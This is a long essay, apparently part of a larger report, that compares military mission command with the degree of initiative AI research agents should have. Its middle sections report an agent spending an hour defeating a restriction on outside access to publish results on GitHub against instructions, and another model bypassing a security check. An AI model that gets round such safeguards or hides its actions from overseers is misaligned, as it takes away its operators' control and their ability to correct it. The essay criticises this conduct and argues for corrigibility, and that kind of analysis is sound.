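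The test is less clear when a subordinate is under several orders. In the winter of 1941–42 Lieutenant Colonel Werner von Raesfeld led a German battlegroup whose mission was to stop Soviet forces from outflanking a corps. It did so for some days, until a Soviet breakthrough threatened to surround the group. Hitler had forbidden all retreat on pain of court martial. Raesfeld took his men out through the last gap anyway, and later described this as his duty to prevent further loss of life. The breakthrough had made his mission obsolete, but it could not excuse breaking Hitler's ban, which was issued with just such situations in mind. If Raesfeld was justified, it was on moral grounds, which the five conditions don't cover.

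A subordinate who asks before departing from an order benefits from what the superior knows, so the requirement to ask is lifted only when asking would take too long. In the First World War, Colonel Fritz von Lossberg worked out that a message took eight to ten hours each way between the front line and a division's headquarters during a battle. The German army then let front-line battalion commanders give up outposts and order counterattacks without waiting for permission.

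A departure from an order remains useful to other units if it still serves the commander's intent. If a company leaves the hill it was holding to block a road, the neighbouring companies still need someone to block that road. *Truppenführung* praises autonomy as the basis of great successes and warns in the same paragraph against letting it become arbitrariness.

Reporting lets the superior adjust the plan, warn neighbouring units or reverse the decision. The 1933 manual added the duty to report, and Sonnenberger suggests that the spread of radio was the reason. During the invasion of France in 1940, General Heinz Guderian had orders to keep his command post where it was and send only strong reconnaissance forward. Instead he pressed on, leading from the front and keeping in touch with his command post by cable so that the German army's own signals intelligence wouldn't notice the advance.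 The campaign succeeded, and admirers often cite Guderian as a model of initiative, but he did not report his departure from the order, and he had already received his superior's decision.

In December 1941, Lieutenant General Hans Graf von Sponeck twice asked for permission to withdraw from the Kerch peninsula in Crimea, and General Erich von Manstein refused both times. When Soviet troops landed behind him, Sponeck ordered the withdrawal and informed Manstein, whose order to halt it did not reach Sponeck's command post. Manstein believed that Sponeck had cut the radio link on purpose, while Sponeck's operations officer blamed the weather, a shortage of sets and the loss of a telephone exchange. A tribunal under Hermann Göring sentenced Sponeck to death. Hitler reduced the sentence to six years in prison, and Sponeck was still there when Heinrich Himmler had him killed in 1944. Sonnenberger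 considers the withdrawal professionally sound and the trial a political show to frighten other commanders. Officers who see a colleague punished like this have a reason to report less. According to ADP 6-0, subordinates use initiative more willingly when they believe the commander will support the outcome.

A subordinate who must answer for the result has a reason to weigh the decision first. Sonnenberger found that people have judged departures afterwards by whether they worked, which rewards reckless officers who were lucky and punishes careful ones who weren't. He wants armies to fix the acceptable degree of initiative beforehand. The first four conditions allow this because anyone can check, without knowing who won, whether the captain had new information, could have asked, served the purpose and reported.

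### An agent that can nearly always ask

An AI research agent's messages arrive at once, so the condition that a subordinate be unable to ask first almost never holds if read literally. An agent that kept strictly to today's German doctrine could therefore hardly ever depart from an order. But the director's attention is limited. If a researcher runs sixteen agents, and each asks one question an hour that takes five minutes to understand and answer, the questions would take eighty minutes of the researcher's time every hour.

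There is a good case for letting agents act anyway. A director who answers questions all day is doing work that delegation was meant to remove. They will also probably start approving requests without reading them, and such approvals are less useful than a clear note afterwards. Most questions concern small matters that the agent understands better than the director, such as whether to replace a broken software library.

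An agent that thinks its order is out of date has reason to wait for the director, because delay usually does less harm in research than in battle. An experiment that starts on Monday instead of Friday usually loses a weekend of computing time. Sixteen copies of one model might also all misread an order in the same way, which sixteen captains would seldom do. If the agent departs from the order without waiting, it relies on a judgement the director has not checked.

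In place of the second condition, an agent can ask whether waiting would be worse than having to undo a mistake. Suppose the agent in the last section's truthfulness example finds the faulty answer key on a Friday night, with orders to produce a plot using that key. It can recalculate the scores without the faulty questions in a few minutes, keep the original plot beside the new one, and report what it did, so nobody loses anything if it was mistaken. But retraining a model that other teams use could waste many people's work, so the agent should ask first even if the answer takes until Monday.

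The trade-off between delay and harm doesn't apply to limits. The agent must wait for permission before opening the reserved test questions, however long that takes. The director set this limit because an agent in the middle of a problem is badly placed to weigh the harm. If the agent could reconsider the limit each time, it would be only a suggestion.

The last two conditions, reporting and answering for the result, also change. An agent's report is of little use if the important line is deep in a long log, so that line needs to come first and be short. An agent also has no rank or pension to lose. The company can take away its permissions or retrain it, but nobody knows whether that prospect influences an agent as the prospect of a court martial influences an officer. The people who delegated the work remain accountable, and they need to rely more on the limits and the reports.

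### Whose orders the NanoGPT agent followed

OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a real departure by an AI agent. OpenAI's staff were making limited, monitored use of a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one internal test, they had it work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The agent devised a new way of lowering the *learning rate*, which governs how much each training step changes the small model, and improved the result significantly.

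The staff had told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The contest's instructions tell entrants to submit their results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past a restriction that blocked its outside access, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

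The publication served the intent of the people who run the speedrun, who want improvements made public so that others can build on them. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but several participants had already seen the method. Six successive record submissions, going from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, during a test by the company Prime Intellect.

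The speedrun's organisers had no authority over the model. OpenAI had set the task and decided where the results should go. An officer can tell a superior's order from a notice on a wall by who issued it. An agent receives both its orders and its reading material as text, so it has to work out which writers are entitled to direct it. Serving someone's intent can excuse a departure from an order only if that person is in the chain of command.

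Against the five conditions, the model did badly:

- Nothing had changed. The contest's rules were there from the beginning, and "only to Slack" still meant the same thing after the model had its result.
- It had time to ask. OpenAI mentions no attempt to do so, although the model spent an hour on the restriction and a question would have taken seconds.
- It broke a limit. This is the most serious failure, because it would still count as divergence if the model had met all the other conditions.
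- OpenAI doesn't describe any report by the model to the staff. Anyone could see the submission itself, which may be how the company came to close it so quickly.
- The company bore the consequences. Closing the submission could not make other people forget the method, so the correction came too late to undo the main effect.

OpenAI's post doesn't establish why the model failed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. The model may have lost track of the instruction about Slack. Even if it had, the restriction was a second piece of evidence that the staff didn't want it reaching the outside world. The model may also have remembered both instructions and chosen the wrong one.

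In a second incident, the model set out to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and bypassed a security check in the process. It said openly that it was doing this, both in its comments to the user and in its reasoning. It therefore met the reporting condition in a sense but still broke a limit, as a captain would if he radioed headquarters that he was blowing up the bridge.

A statement of purpose might have helped with the first half of the NanoGPT episode. If the staff had explained that the company wanted to decide for itself whether to publish, the model would have had a basis for deciding which of the two instructions took priority. It would have needed something else to keep it from spending an hour trying to get around the restriction.

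OpenAI paused the model's internal use, added safeguards that include monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. It made the first safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been adjusting them to interrupt people less. Each needless interruption uses up some of the director's attention.

### Nelson at Copenhagen

The instruction about Slack was in force before the model started work. A harder case is when a subordinate is ordered to stop partway through the work and thinks the order is wrong. Naval history has a famous example.

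On 2 April 1801 a British fleet attacked the Danish warships and floating batteries moored in front of Copenhagen. Britain wanted to force Denmark out of an alliance of northern powers that threatened British trade and naval supplies. Admiral Sir Hyde Parker, the commander, stayed several miles off with the heavier ships. His second-in-command, Horatio Nelson, took twelve ships of the line into the channel near the city, and three of them ran aground. After about three hours of fighting, Parker signalled to discontinue the action. Nelson had his ship acknowledge the signal but kept his own signal for close action flying. According to a well-known story, which may be embellished, he put the telescope to his blind eye and said he really did not see Parker's signal. The Danish fire slackened later that afternoon, Nelson proposed a truce, and the Danes accepted.

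Nelson meets the five conditions fairly well. Parker had given the signal with a poor view of the fighting, so he might well have decided otherwise had he known what Nelson knew. Sending a boat to ask him and bring back an answer would have taken too long. Winning served the purpose of the expedition, while retreat would have taken damaged ships past a fort that was still firing. Nelson also accepted responsibility, reportedly remarking afterwards that he had fought against orders and might hang for it. He was weakest on reporting, because although Parker could in principle see the signal for close action, Nelson sent no message that he was refusing to stop.

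It is not certain that Nelson disobeyed. In Robert Southey's 1813 biography of Nelson, Parker tells an officer that Nelson will disregard the signal if he can continue successfully, and that otherwise it will excuse his retreat. By some accounts, Parker also sent Captain Robert Otway across in a boat with permission for Nelson to continue. But this version flatters both admirals, which is a reason for caution, and the signal flags did not indicate that obeying was optional. Captain Edward Riou, who led the smaller ships, took them as an order and withdrew, and a shot killed him as his ship turned away.

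If Parker's signal only gave Nelson permission to withdraw, Nelson was free to fight on, and the battle is no precedent for ignoring a recall. If it was an order, he disobeyed it, and he became a hero largely because he won. Either way, two experienced officers saw the same flags and did opposite things. A research director can avoid this by always using one message for "stop" and a different one for "stop if you think it is going badly".

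Corrigibility is the disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting. A corrigible captain in Nelson's position would tell the admiral, if there was time, that retreat looked more dangerous than staying, and would then retreat. If Nelson's judgement was right, Britain would have lost the victory and perhaps some ships that way. Defenders of corrigibility have to accept such losses. They argue that a superior can't tell in advance which subordinates have Nelson's judgement and which have only his confidence. Parker at least had Nelson's long record to go on, including the destruction of a French fleet at the Nile in 1798. AI companies replace their models every few months, so a director seldom has a comparable record.

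### Freedom of method without freedom to refuse a stop

If an agent obeys a stop order only when it agrees that stopping serves the intent, the order has little more effect than advice. Directors need stop orders for when the agent's judgement has gone wrong, and the agent will then usually have a reason for continuing that it finds convincing.

Whether an agent should obey an order to stop depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does compared with wrongly carrying on. Suppose an agent and its director disagree about stopping a hundred times, and the agent is right in ninety of them. If each mistaken stop wastes one day, always obeying wastes ninety days. If the agent never obeys, it does damage in the other ten cases. Obeying is therefore the better policy if that damage averages more than nine days' work per case, even though the agent is usually right. A single leak of confidential work,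 or a corrupted dataset that other teams rely on, can do far more damage than that. At Copenhagen a mistaken stop might have lost several ships, so disobeying could have been the better choice. A mistaken stop usually does less harm in research, because a training run can often resume from a saved copy.

Some research tasks are dangerous to abandon halfway, such as moving a shared database between machines. For those, the director needs to settle beforehand what "stop" means. It might mean that the agent finishes copying the current file, locks the database and does nothing more, all within five minutes. If the agent decides during the task what counts as a safe stopping point, it can keep finding reasons to continue.

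Armies have long combined freedom in one matter with strict control in another. In the German offensives of 1918, the assault infantry chose its own way past enemy strongpoints, while the army kept central control of its artillery. Sonnenberger distinguishes between choosing how to carry out a mission, departing from the mission within the intent, and departing from the intent itself on one's professional judgement. A research director could, without contradiction, give an agent complete freedom over method, let it depart from assigned tasks when the departure is easy to undo, and forbid any departure from the intent, the limits or a stop order.

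It may still be hard to train agents to tell an obstacle from a restriction. A good research agent should treat a failed installation as a problem to solve and a blocked connection as a decision that somebody has made, but during a task both can appear as error messages. OpenAI attributes the behaviour of its long-running model to the same persistence that makes it useful. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying.

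As the example of Guderian's cable suggests, an agent could obey every stop order it receives and still escape correction by keeping its director from learning anything that would prompt a stop order. A rule against refusing therefore has to cover concealment too, which is much harder for a director to check than whether the agent halts when told.

### Two proposals for AI systems that accept correction

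Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, have worked on versions of this problem for years. Max Harms proposes building an AI whose only goal is to be corrigible. It would see itself as a possibly flawed tool and focus on enabling its *principal*, the person or group it answers to, to find and fix the flaws. If asked for coffee, it would confirm that the principal wanted it hot and black, check that nobody would mind it taking the coffee, and then bring it. It would act in ways that are easy to see and undo, report its own thoughts honestly, and shut down without protest.

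Harms thinks it would be easier to make an AI corrigible than to give it good values, for two main reasons. First, corrigibility is a simpler idea than human morality, so training is more likely to get it roughly right. Second, a largely corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible, because it would let its principal repair the parts that weren't yet corrigible. Harms compares this to a marble rolling downhill to the right spot from anywhere nearby. Most other goals give an AI a reason to resist correction. An AI that wants to make paperclips, for example, has a reason to resist being changed into one that doesn't. Harms would train the AI on examples of corrigible behaviour, then expose it very gradually to unfamiliar situations, adding each failure to the training before making it any more intelligent.

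The argument depends on the first attempt producing an agent that is close enough to fully corrigible. Harms expects an AI that is only slightly corrigible to try to remove that trait to protect its other goals. He also thinks it is a mistake to combine corrigibility with other ultimate goals. That counts against the simplest way of adding it to mission command, which would be to build an agent that cares about the research purpose for its own sake and also about accepting correction. When the two conflict, such an agent has a reason to put the purpose first, as Nelson did. Under Harms's scheme, the agent would pursue the purpose only because the director had asked for it.

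In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) proposes that the central goal of artificial general intelligence should be to do what its principal means, and to check with the principal. By artificial general intelligence he means AI that can learn and reason about as widely as people do. He compares such an AI to a good employee. When the boss asks for a report for the first time, the employee repeats back which report it will be, where the figures will come from and when it will be ready. An employee told to raise sales of one product doesn't do it by ruining sales of another. An employee told to set up a European division consults the boss about the plan before spending the budget, even if sure that the plan is good.

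In a backbrief, the subordinate repeats the task back to the superior. Herd also asks whether an action leaves the superior free to give new instructions, a test that armies don't state so directly. An agent that used all its allotted computing time on a brilliant departure from its orders would fail this test even if it reported everything, because the director could no longer have it do anything else.

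Herd's agent follows past, present and future instructions, and he admits this creates a problem. An agent that aims to carry out future commands has a reason to avoid being shut down. In the extreme, it might gather power to be ready for anything its principal could ask. Herd hopes people can find and correct such tendencies while the systems are still weak, by asking the systems how they would interpret various commands. He thinks this could work if the systems improve over months or years, but might be hopeless if they improve much faster.

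Critics also doubt that "what I mean" has a definite meaning. If a director tells an agent to find out why a model became less truthful, the agent could plot the scores, question the answer key, or conclude that the team has the wrong idea of truthfulness and try to change it. Each response goes further than the last in working out what the director would want, and the instruction doesn't specify where to stop. Checking helps only if the agent notices that it has gone too far. Herd later became less optimistic. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he considers the approach harder than he had thought and also more likely to be used, because it is already developers' main target in practice.

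### Obedience in the wrong hands

If an AI accepts every correction, what it does depends largely on who is correcting it. Harms considers misuse probably the greatest flaw in his proposal. If told to build a biological weapon, his AI would ask repeatedly whether the principal understood the consequences, and then build it. Herd worries that vicious people are more likely than others to end up in charge, and he wouldn't want to be a principal himself because it would make him a target.

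Some critics go further and propose that an AI should accept a correction only if its original designers, properly informed, would have wanted it. They argue that a dictator has always needed generals, police and officials, any of whom might refuse, and that a workforce of perfectly obedient AIs would remove that check. But the AI would have to judge what the designers would have wanted, and a stop order exists because that judgement may be faulty. A badly trained AI could refuse every correction while sincerely believing it was being loyal to its designers.

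Mission command gives no protection here either. The German officers in this section had great freedom in choosing their methods and used it to serve a criminal government. Some openly refused particular orders. In November 1941 Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt reported that he could not carry out Hitler's order to hold the ground around Rostov, and asked Hitler to change it or dismiss him. Hitler dismissed him, then had to accept the withdrawal. Sonnenberger warns against reading such cases as resistance, because these commanders believed in obeying the regime. German law now requires soldiers to disobey an order that would make them commit a crime.

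Rundstedt declined to carry out the order, gave his reason, and left his superior free to replace him. An AI agent could likewise refuse to build a weapon without hiding anything, sabotaging the project or resisting shutdown. AI developers' own documents on model behaviour draw similar lines. If an agent declines a task, the director can give it to someone else, but the director has no easy remedy for an agent that refuses to stop.

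A determined tyrant could still train the scruples out of an agent that never resists retraining. People have to guard against this, for instance with a rule that no single person in a company can change what its agents will refuse to do.

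## Where command by intent produced useful initiative

Letting a captain depart from an order is useful only if he sometimes decides better than the colonel who issued it. The captain usually has less experience and knows less about the rest of the battle, but he can see what is in front of him. Captain Adolf von Schell, a German exchange officer at the US Army's infantry school in the 1930s, gave this as the reason his army allowed such freedom. In a passage reprinted by Small Wars Journal, he calls the commander on the ground "the only one who can correctly judge existing conditions".

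### Deciding where the information is

Under detailed command, a captain who sees that the enemy has left a bridge unguarded radios the brigade, where staff officers compare his report with others and the commander decides what to order. His radio message is short, so it leaves out most of what he saw. Under mission command, the superior explains the purpose once, before the action, and the captain combines it with what he sees to decide what to do. The purpose fits into a few sentences and seldom changes during the day, while the facts in front of a company take far longer to describe and can change within minutes.

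Suppose the captain would make the right choice 70% of the time and the brigade commander, who sees more of the battle, 90% of the time. If an answer from the commander takes forty minutes, and half of all such opportunities are gone by then, asking first succeeds 45% of the time and acting at once succeeds 70% of the time. If the opportunity would still be there tomorrow, asking first is better, succeeding 90% of the time instead of 70%.

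So delegation helps most when the subordinate knows things that are hard to pass up the chain, opportunities are brief, and messages are slow or the enemy can cut them. It helps less when the right choice depends on what neighbouring units are doing, which the superior knows better. The subordinate must also be competent and know the purpose, or the captain's seven in ten might fall to four. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces the Prussian doctrine to similar pressures, namely the distances and speed of nineteenth-century war.

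### A day in the Ardennes

Germany attacked France and the Low Countries on 10 May 1940. The main attack came through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Luxembourg and Belgium. Heinz Guderian's XIX Panzer Corps, with three armoured divisions, led it towards the river Meuse at Sedan. Rothbrust (1988) reconstructed the corps' advance almost hour by hour in *The Cut of the Scythe*.

At 10:00 a small forward detachment reached the Belgian border near Martelange. As planned, it began taking up positions to watch the Belgians until the rest of the division arrived. Lieutenant-Colonel Hermann Balck, who commanded the advance guard, had driven ahead of his own troops. He saw two bunkers across the river and attacked without waiting for artillery or aircraft. Scout cars fired at the bunkers while riflemen crossed and got behind them. Half an hour later the Germans had taken both bunkers, five prisoners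 and two machine guns. Balck then radioed the division for permission to go on to the village of Fauvillers, and the division commander agreed. He had attacked the bunkers on his own initiative when a delay would have given the Belgians time, and he asked permission for the next move when he could get an answer by radio.

A battalion under Lieutenant-Colonel Garski had landed behind the Belgian lines that morning in light aircraft, mostly in the wrong places. Garski spent three hours with nine men. Captain Krueger, who commanded the other group, came down about ten kilometres from his landing zone. He asked civilians where he was, had his men requisition bicycles, horses and motorcycles, and set off to find Garski. A fight with Belgian troops forced him to give up the vehicles and go across country on foot. The two groups met at about 16:00, and with about 80 per cent of the original force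 they took Fauvillers soon after 17:00. No plan covered this, but both officers knew that the landing was meant to open the road for the tanks.

Another officer used the same latitude badly. A lieutenant whose team was to destroy Luxembourg's main telephone exchange ran into a patrol on the way. He decided to wait for the army at an old mill, and the exchange probably carried warnings to France and Belgium all night.

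The day's best example of broken communication was on the Belgian side. Captain Bricart's company held the village of Bodange, on the division's route. On orders, he had destroyed the telephone exchange there, and Garski's men cut other lines and controlled the roads. At 12:30 he was ordered to stand his ground, and an order to retreat, sent at 13:00, never reached him. He held off the advance guard for five and a half hours, until his men ran out of ammunition, and died in a last attempt to get them out. Most of the Belgian obstacles had no troops covering them, and German engineers cleared them quickly, so Bricart's company delayed the invasion more by missing its order to retreat than most companies did by following the plan.

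Balck opened the border at Martelange in half an hour, but his division was then held up at Bodange for the afternoon and went little further that day.

### Across the Meuse

The corps reached Sedan on the evening of 12 May. Its superior, General Ewald von Kleist, ordered it to cross the river at 16:00 the next day. Guderian objected that one of his three divisions would not be in place. Kleist refused to change the time, and Guderian later conceded that forcing the pace was probably an advantage. The staff had little time to write orders, so they reused those from a recent war game with the times changed, and practice had already given everyone the same picture of the operation.

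Guderian had arranged with the air force for small attacks throughout the day, to keep the French gunners under cover. Kleist arranged a single mass raid instead. The air commander, Bruno Loerzer, followed the original plan and said afterwards that the new order had arrived too late. That explanation was convenient for him, and nobody seems to have challenged it.

According to Miskimon, Balck's regiment crossed in boats within minutes, attacked the nearest bunkers and widened its foothold. Further upstream, French fire destroyed most of another division's boats. Walter Rubarth, an engineer sergeant, got across with about a dozen men and took a series of bunkers, which opened a gap for the infantry. Around midnight Balck pushed his exhausted men on to the heights south of the river because he expected the French to defend them strongly by morning.

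Lafontaine, the French general at Sedan, had infantry and a battalion of tanks available for a counterattack that evening, but he waited for orders from his corps and did not attack until after seven the next morning. By then German tanks had crossed a newly built bridge and were coming up to meet him. Days later, further north, General Prioux was eager to strike the Germans' flank but also lacked orders to act. According to Weapons and Warfare's *The Weygand Plan*, he telephoned his superior on 17 May and learned that he might be useful to a neighbouring army, but that this "was not an order". He was to do nothing without consulting the army group, so he went looking for its commander.

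On 14 May Guderian turned two divisions west and left the third, with one extra regiment, to hold the heights south of Sedan. By his own account nobody had told him what to do once he was over the river. He had told Hitler in March that he meant to drive for the English Channel, and Hitler had not objected.

### The halt orders

The army's high command had put the cautious Kleist over Guderian partly to restrain him, according to Weapons and Warfare. On the night of 15 May, Kleist told Guderian to halt and consolidate. After a heated argument, Kleist allowed him another 24 hours, and Guderian's leading troops used them to get about 80 kilometres beyond the Meuse.

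On the morning of 17 May Kleist flew in and accused Guderian of ignoring orders. Guderian asked to be relieved of his command, and Kleist agreed. That afternoon General Wilhelm List arrived from the army above them with a settlement. The order to halt had come from the top and Guderian had to obey it, but he could carry out a "reconnaissance in force" as long as his headquarters stayed where it was. Guderian read the phrase as broadly as he could, with the help of the telephone cable described in the previous section. His troops took Amiens and Abbeville on 20 May, and that night a battalion reached the sea. This cut off more than a million Allied soldiers in the north.

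Whether this was mission command depends on whose intent counts. The campaign plan of February 1940 sent the armoured force to the mouth of the Somme, so Guderian was carrying out the plan. The commanders who stopped him feared a French attack from the south, because the German infantry was still days behind. By 17 May Franz Halder, the army's chief of staff, also wanted to press on, while Hitler wanted to wait. Guderian knew that the French in front of him had collapsed, but neither he nor his superiors knew what reserves the French had beyond his flank. Charles de Gaulle's improvised armoured division attacked near Guderian's headquarters that day, but it was weak and had little support. France turned out to have no large reserve to send. Guderian's judgement was good, but a stronger French attack could have proved Kleist right.

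Guderian obeyed a later order from Hitler, which stopped the tanks short of Dunkirk on 24 May for more than two days. By early June about 338,000 Allied soldiers had escaped by sea. In *Erinnerungen eines Soldaten*, Guderian (1960) calls the order disastrous. He admits in the foreword that his memory may be wrong on details, and he had an obvious interest in blaming Hitler. Historians still dispute whether the worn-down tanks could have crossed the wet ground and taken the port.

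### How much the doctrine explains

Western armies studied these victories after 1945 and concluded that mission command was central to them, according to the abstract of *Moltke’s Mission Command Philosophy*. *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*, published by The Strategy Bridge, claims that mission command is widely regarded as the best command philosophy in military history.

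The German success also had causes other than initiative. Karl-Heinz Frieser's definition of *Blitzkrieg*, quoted in a Quarterly Review essay, depends on concentrated tanks and aircraft, surprise and speed. The reviewer in New York Journal of Books' *Blitzkrieg* notes that the French had better tanks but had spread many of them out to support infantry, and gives part of the credit to the much greater freedom of German generals. According to the publisher's summary of *Blitzkrieg-Legende* (Frieser, 2022), the German leadership had expected battles lasting years and had not planned a lightning war. That strengthens the case for initiative, since the speed must have come largely from officers on the spot, but it also means that much of the initiative ran against what their superiors wanted.

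Historians also doubt that the German army usually behaved this way. Marco Sigg studied how the doctrine was practised from the 1860s to 1945, and Stahel's *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)* summarises his results. In three Second World War divisions that Sigg studied, lower commanders rarely acted without consulting a superior. Better radios and generals who led from the front left them little room to act on their own. A 1944 training document put deviation from orders at 5 per cent. But senior commanders often went well beyond their orders, out of ambition and rivalry as well as insight. Stahel concludes that the doctrine never had a golden age.

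Sigg's divisions were mostly defending in Russia, where there was less to gain from a sudden advance. The 5 per cent also covers only departures from orders, so it leaves out a captain who used his freedom to choose his own route to the assigned hill. Still, the figures don't support the idea that the army was full of bold lieutenants.

The First World War fits that picture even less well. Jonathan Boff, a historian at the University of Birmingham, argues in Task & Purpose's *Don't Believe All Those Stories About The Germans And Mission Command* that platoons and companies may have worked this way but that divisions and larger formations did not. For a few months in 1916 Erich Ludendorff and Paul von Hindenburg delegated freely. Then, under pressure, Ludendorff began telling divisions where to put individual anti-tank batteries. Subordinates became afraid to report bad news, so his decisions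 got worse. Boff thinks that pretending to delegate also did harm, because commanders never knew how much authority they had.

The Allies won the Second World War with less freedom at the front. In July 1944 a German commander near Caen was amazed to see a Canadian division stop before an open line to wait for air and artillery support. Task & Purpose's *4 myths of mission command everyone should reconsider* argues that the Allies did give commanders latitude, but at a higher level, where they could mass enough force to win whole campaigns. When one decision moves a lot of artillery and aircraft, the person who can see all of them may well be the best one to decide.

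### Ukraine in the first months of 2022

After Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, small groups of Ukrainian soldiers ambushed the columns advancing on Kyiv with light anti-tank weapons, as The Economist's *What is mission command* describes. The conditions suited delegation because the defenders knew the ground and a stalled column was a target only until it moved again. Encyclopedia Geopolitica (2022) adds that Ukrainian troops had spent nearly a decade fighting in the eastern Donbas region under Russian jamming. The Russians kept to the roads even after they knew the danger of ambushes.

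On 2 March, a Russian force with 43 vehicles arrived at Voznesensk, a town in southern Ukraine, to take the bridge over the Southern Bug river. Ukrainian troops had already blown up a smaller bridge in the Russians' path. Local businessmen had dug up a riverbank to stop vehicles fording the river there, and had blocked streets to steer the column. Residents sent the Russians' positions to the artillery by phone message while anti-tank teams hunted the vehicles. The Russians withdrew the next day, leaving nearly 30 vehicles behind. Most of this account comes from Ukrainian participants who talked to reporters within two weeks.

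Nobody needed to explain the purpose of defending Voznesensk, and a baker and a paratrooper could both work out what would help. This is easier when defending a town than in most other operations.

How much of the success around Kyiv came from small units is less certain. Analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, concluded later in 2022 that massed fire from two artillery brigades had done most to stop the Russians there. Artillery on that scale needs central direction, but it also needs someone near the column to report its position. *Aerorozvidka*, a drone unit that Encyclopedia Geopolitica counts among the war's most successful, became famous for a night attack in which about thirty men on quad bikes hit the head of a long column, but that account comes from the unit's own commander.

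Sources also disagree about where the Ukrainians' initiative came from. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, defence minister in 2019 and 2020, told Fortune (2022) that it came from reforms that handed decisions to the lowest possible level. The Irish Times' *Ukraine’s battlefield agility pays off in war with Russia* (2022) credits the defence reforms of 2016 and American, British and Canadian training. But Jahara Matisek of the US Air Force Academy, who visited Ukraine's military academy in Odesa in 2021, saw "no concept" of mission command there. He told Defense One (2023) that foreign help before 2022 had been very small, but that younger officers with combat experience thought differently. Experience in the Donbas seems the better explanation, with some help from the training. A Korean paper, *A Study on Decentralized Combats of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, also credits mission command, but it reports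 what think tanks and experts had already concluded, so it adds little independent support.

### Ukraine's army since then

Ukraine's army grew very quickly after the invasion, and many of its officers brought older habits of command. The Kyiv Independent's *As Ukraine’s fate hangs in the balance* describes a "Soviet" command culture that damages the war effort. One February, a company commander with the callsign Veter received an order to reinforce another unit's position within a few hours. His superiors told him that four National Guardsmen were holding it. When his four soldiers arrived, the position was not as described, and they knew more about it than the superiors who had given the order.

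Ukrainian brigades and battalions usually have their own budgets and wide discretion in spending them, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Ukraine's military overachieves*. When Russian jamming kept cutting the signal to their purchased drones, operators in the 3rd Army Corps worked on a better relay system in the unit's own research department. They tested it at the front, found a manufacturer and deployed it widely.

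Both accounts can be true, since a corps may let its operators design a radio and still order a platoon to hold a ruined village that the platoon's commander would leave. Oleksandr Kosynskyi, the chief sergeant of Ukraine's armed forces, told the army's news service ArmyInform that mission command means trust instead of micromanagement, but that it doesn't let people do whatever they like, and that the commander makes the final decision after hearing from those who can see the ground. This is how Ukraine's military leaders want the army to work, but its adoption of NATO practice remains gradual and uneven.

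### Armies that teach it and don't do it

In 2019 General Mark Milley, then the US Army's chief of staff, admitted that his army preached mission command without always practising it in daily work. General Stephen Townsend, who ran the army's training, added that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere". The U.S. Army article that quotes them attributes this partly to compulsory training, which over the years had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead and build trust. An officer whose superiors plan every hour of his week in peacetime will go to war without practice at making decisions.

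The army rewrote its manual that year. In *Mission Command*, Alexander (2020), an American major, considers the new manual sound doctrine and blames the confusion on constant changes since 2003. The army had rewritten one of its manuals on the subject five times in that period and another four times, and officers still had no shared understanding of mission command. Many took it to mean good leadership in general, and Alexander finds the same confusion in the final paragraph of Townsend's article.

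Other Western armies have similar difficulties. Eitan Shamir examined how culture shaped the American, British and Israeli armies' interpretations of the doctrine. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* attributes the problem partly to NATO's definition, which writers shorten to "centralised planning and decentralised execution". The shortened version gives a subordinate nothing that a Russian officer lacks, since subordinates carry out plans in any army. The shortening is common. Jensen and Kwon, an American major general, explain mission-type orders in nearly the same words in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025).

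A research director can make the same mistake by telling agents they are free to choose their methods and then specifying the datasets, the model, the statistical tests and the form of the report. An agent is unlikely to point out the contradiction. The director would then be using detailed command without the close supervision that should accompany it.

### Which of these conditions hold in AI research

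AI research agents have local knowledge. An agent that has spent six hours on a failing training run has read the logs, changed the code and seen which fixes failed. The director could read the same files but seldom has the time. Modern military headquarters have a similar problem, because their sensors produce more data than officers can turn into knowledge.

Slow communication and brief opportunities are mostly absent from AI research. A director who is awake can answer an agent at once, and a day's delay usually does research little harm. One exception is a large training run that starts to go wrong overnight and wastes expensive computing time until somebody stops it. Competition between AI companies also creates time pressure, but over weeks and months. It rarely makes one night's wait decisive, though it may tempt a director to skip checks that there was time for.

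In the earlier example, asking beat acting by 90 to 70 when the opportunity would still be there after the wait. Research is usually closer to that case than to Balck's at Martelange, so speed is a weak reason to give AI agents a soldier's freedom. A stronger reason is that the director has too little time to answer their questions well. A director who approves a change after reading about it for thirty seconds may no longer be right nine times in ten, and could do worse than the agent. That supports letting agents make the many small decisions and leaving the few large ones to a person with time to study them.

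Agents also need the common background that Guderian's officers gained by training and rehearsing together. Jensen and Kwon think a soldier could one day state an intent to a swarm of machines, if the algorithm shared enough "contextual reference points" with the soldier. They propose building up these reference points by recording how people make decisions in exercises. A laboratory could similarly document its past projects, including the ones its researchers abandoned and why.

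## Commanders who departed from their superior's intent

Balck at Martelange and Krueger with his requisitioned bicycles acted without orders and did roughly what their superiors would have wanted. Other officers took as much freedom or more, and at least some of their superiors wished they hadn't. The four commanders in this section were all able and experienced, and each went wrong in a different way.

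### Stuart's ride before Gettysburg, 1863

In June 1863, during the American Civil War, Robert E. Lee marched a Confederate army north towards Pennsylvania, keeping the Blue Ridge Mountains between himself and the Union army under Joseph Hooker. J. E. B. Stuart's cavalry guarded the mountain passes and supplied most of what Lee knew about the enemy.

Lee wrote to Stuart twice in two days about what to do next. On 22 June, he asked whether Stuart knew where Hooker was, and said he feared Hooker would "steal a march on us" and cross the Potomac unnoticed. If Stuart found that Hooker was moving north, and two brigades could hold the passes, he could take his other three into Maryland. There he was to join the right of Richard Ewell's corps, which was leading the advance, guard its flank and keep Ewell informed of the enemy's movements.

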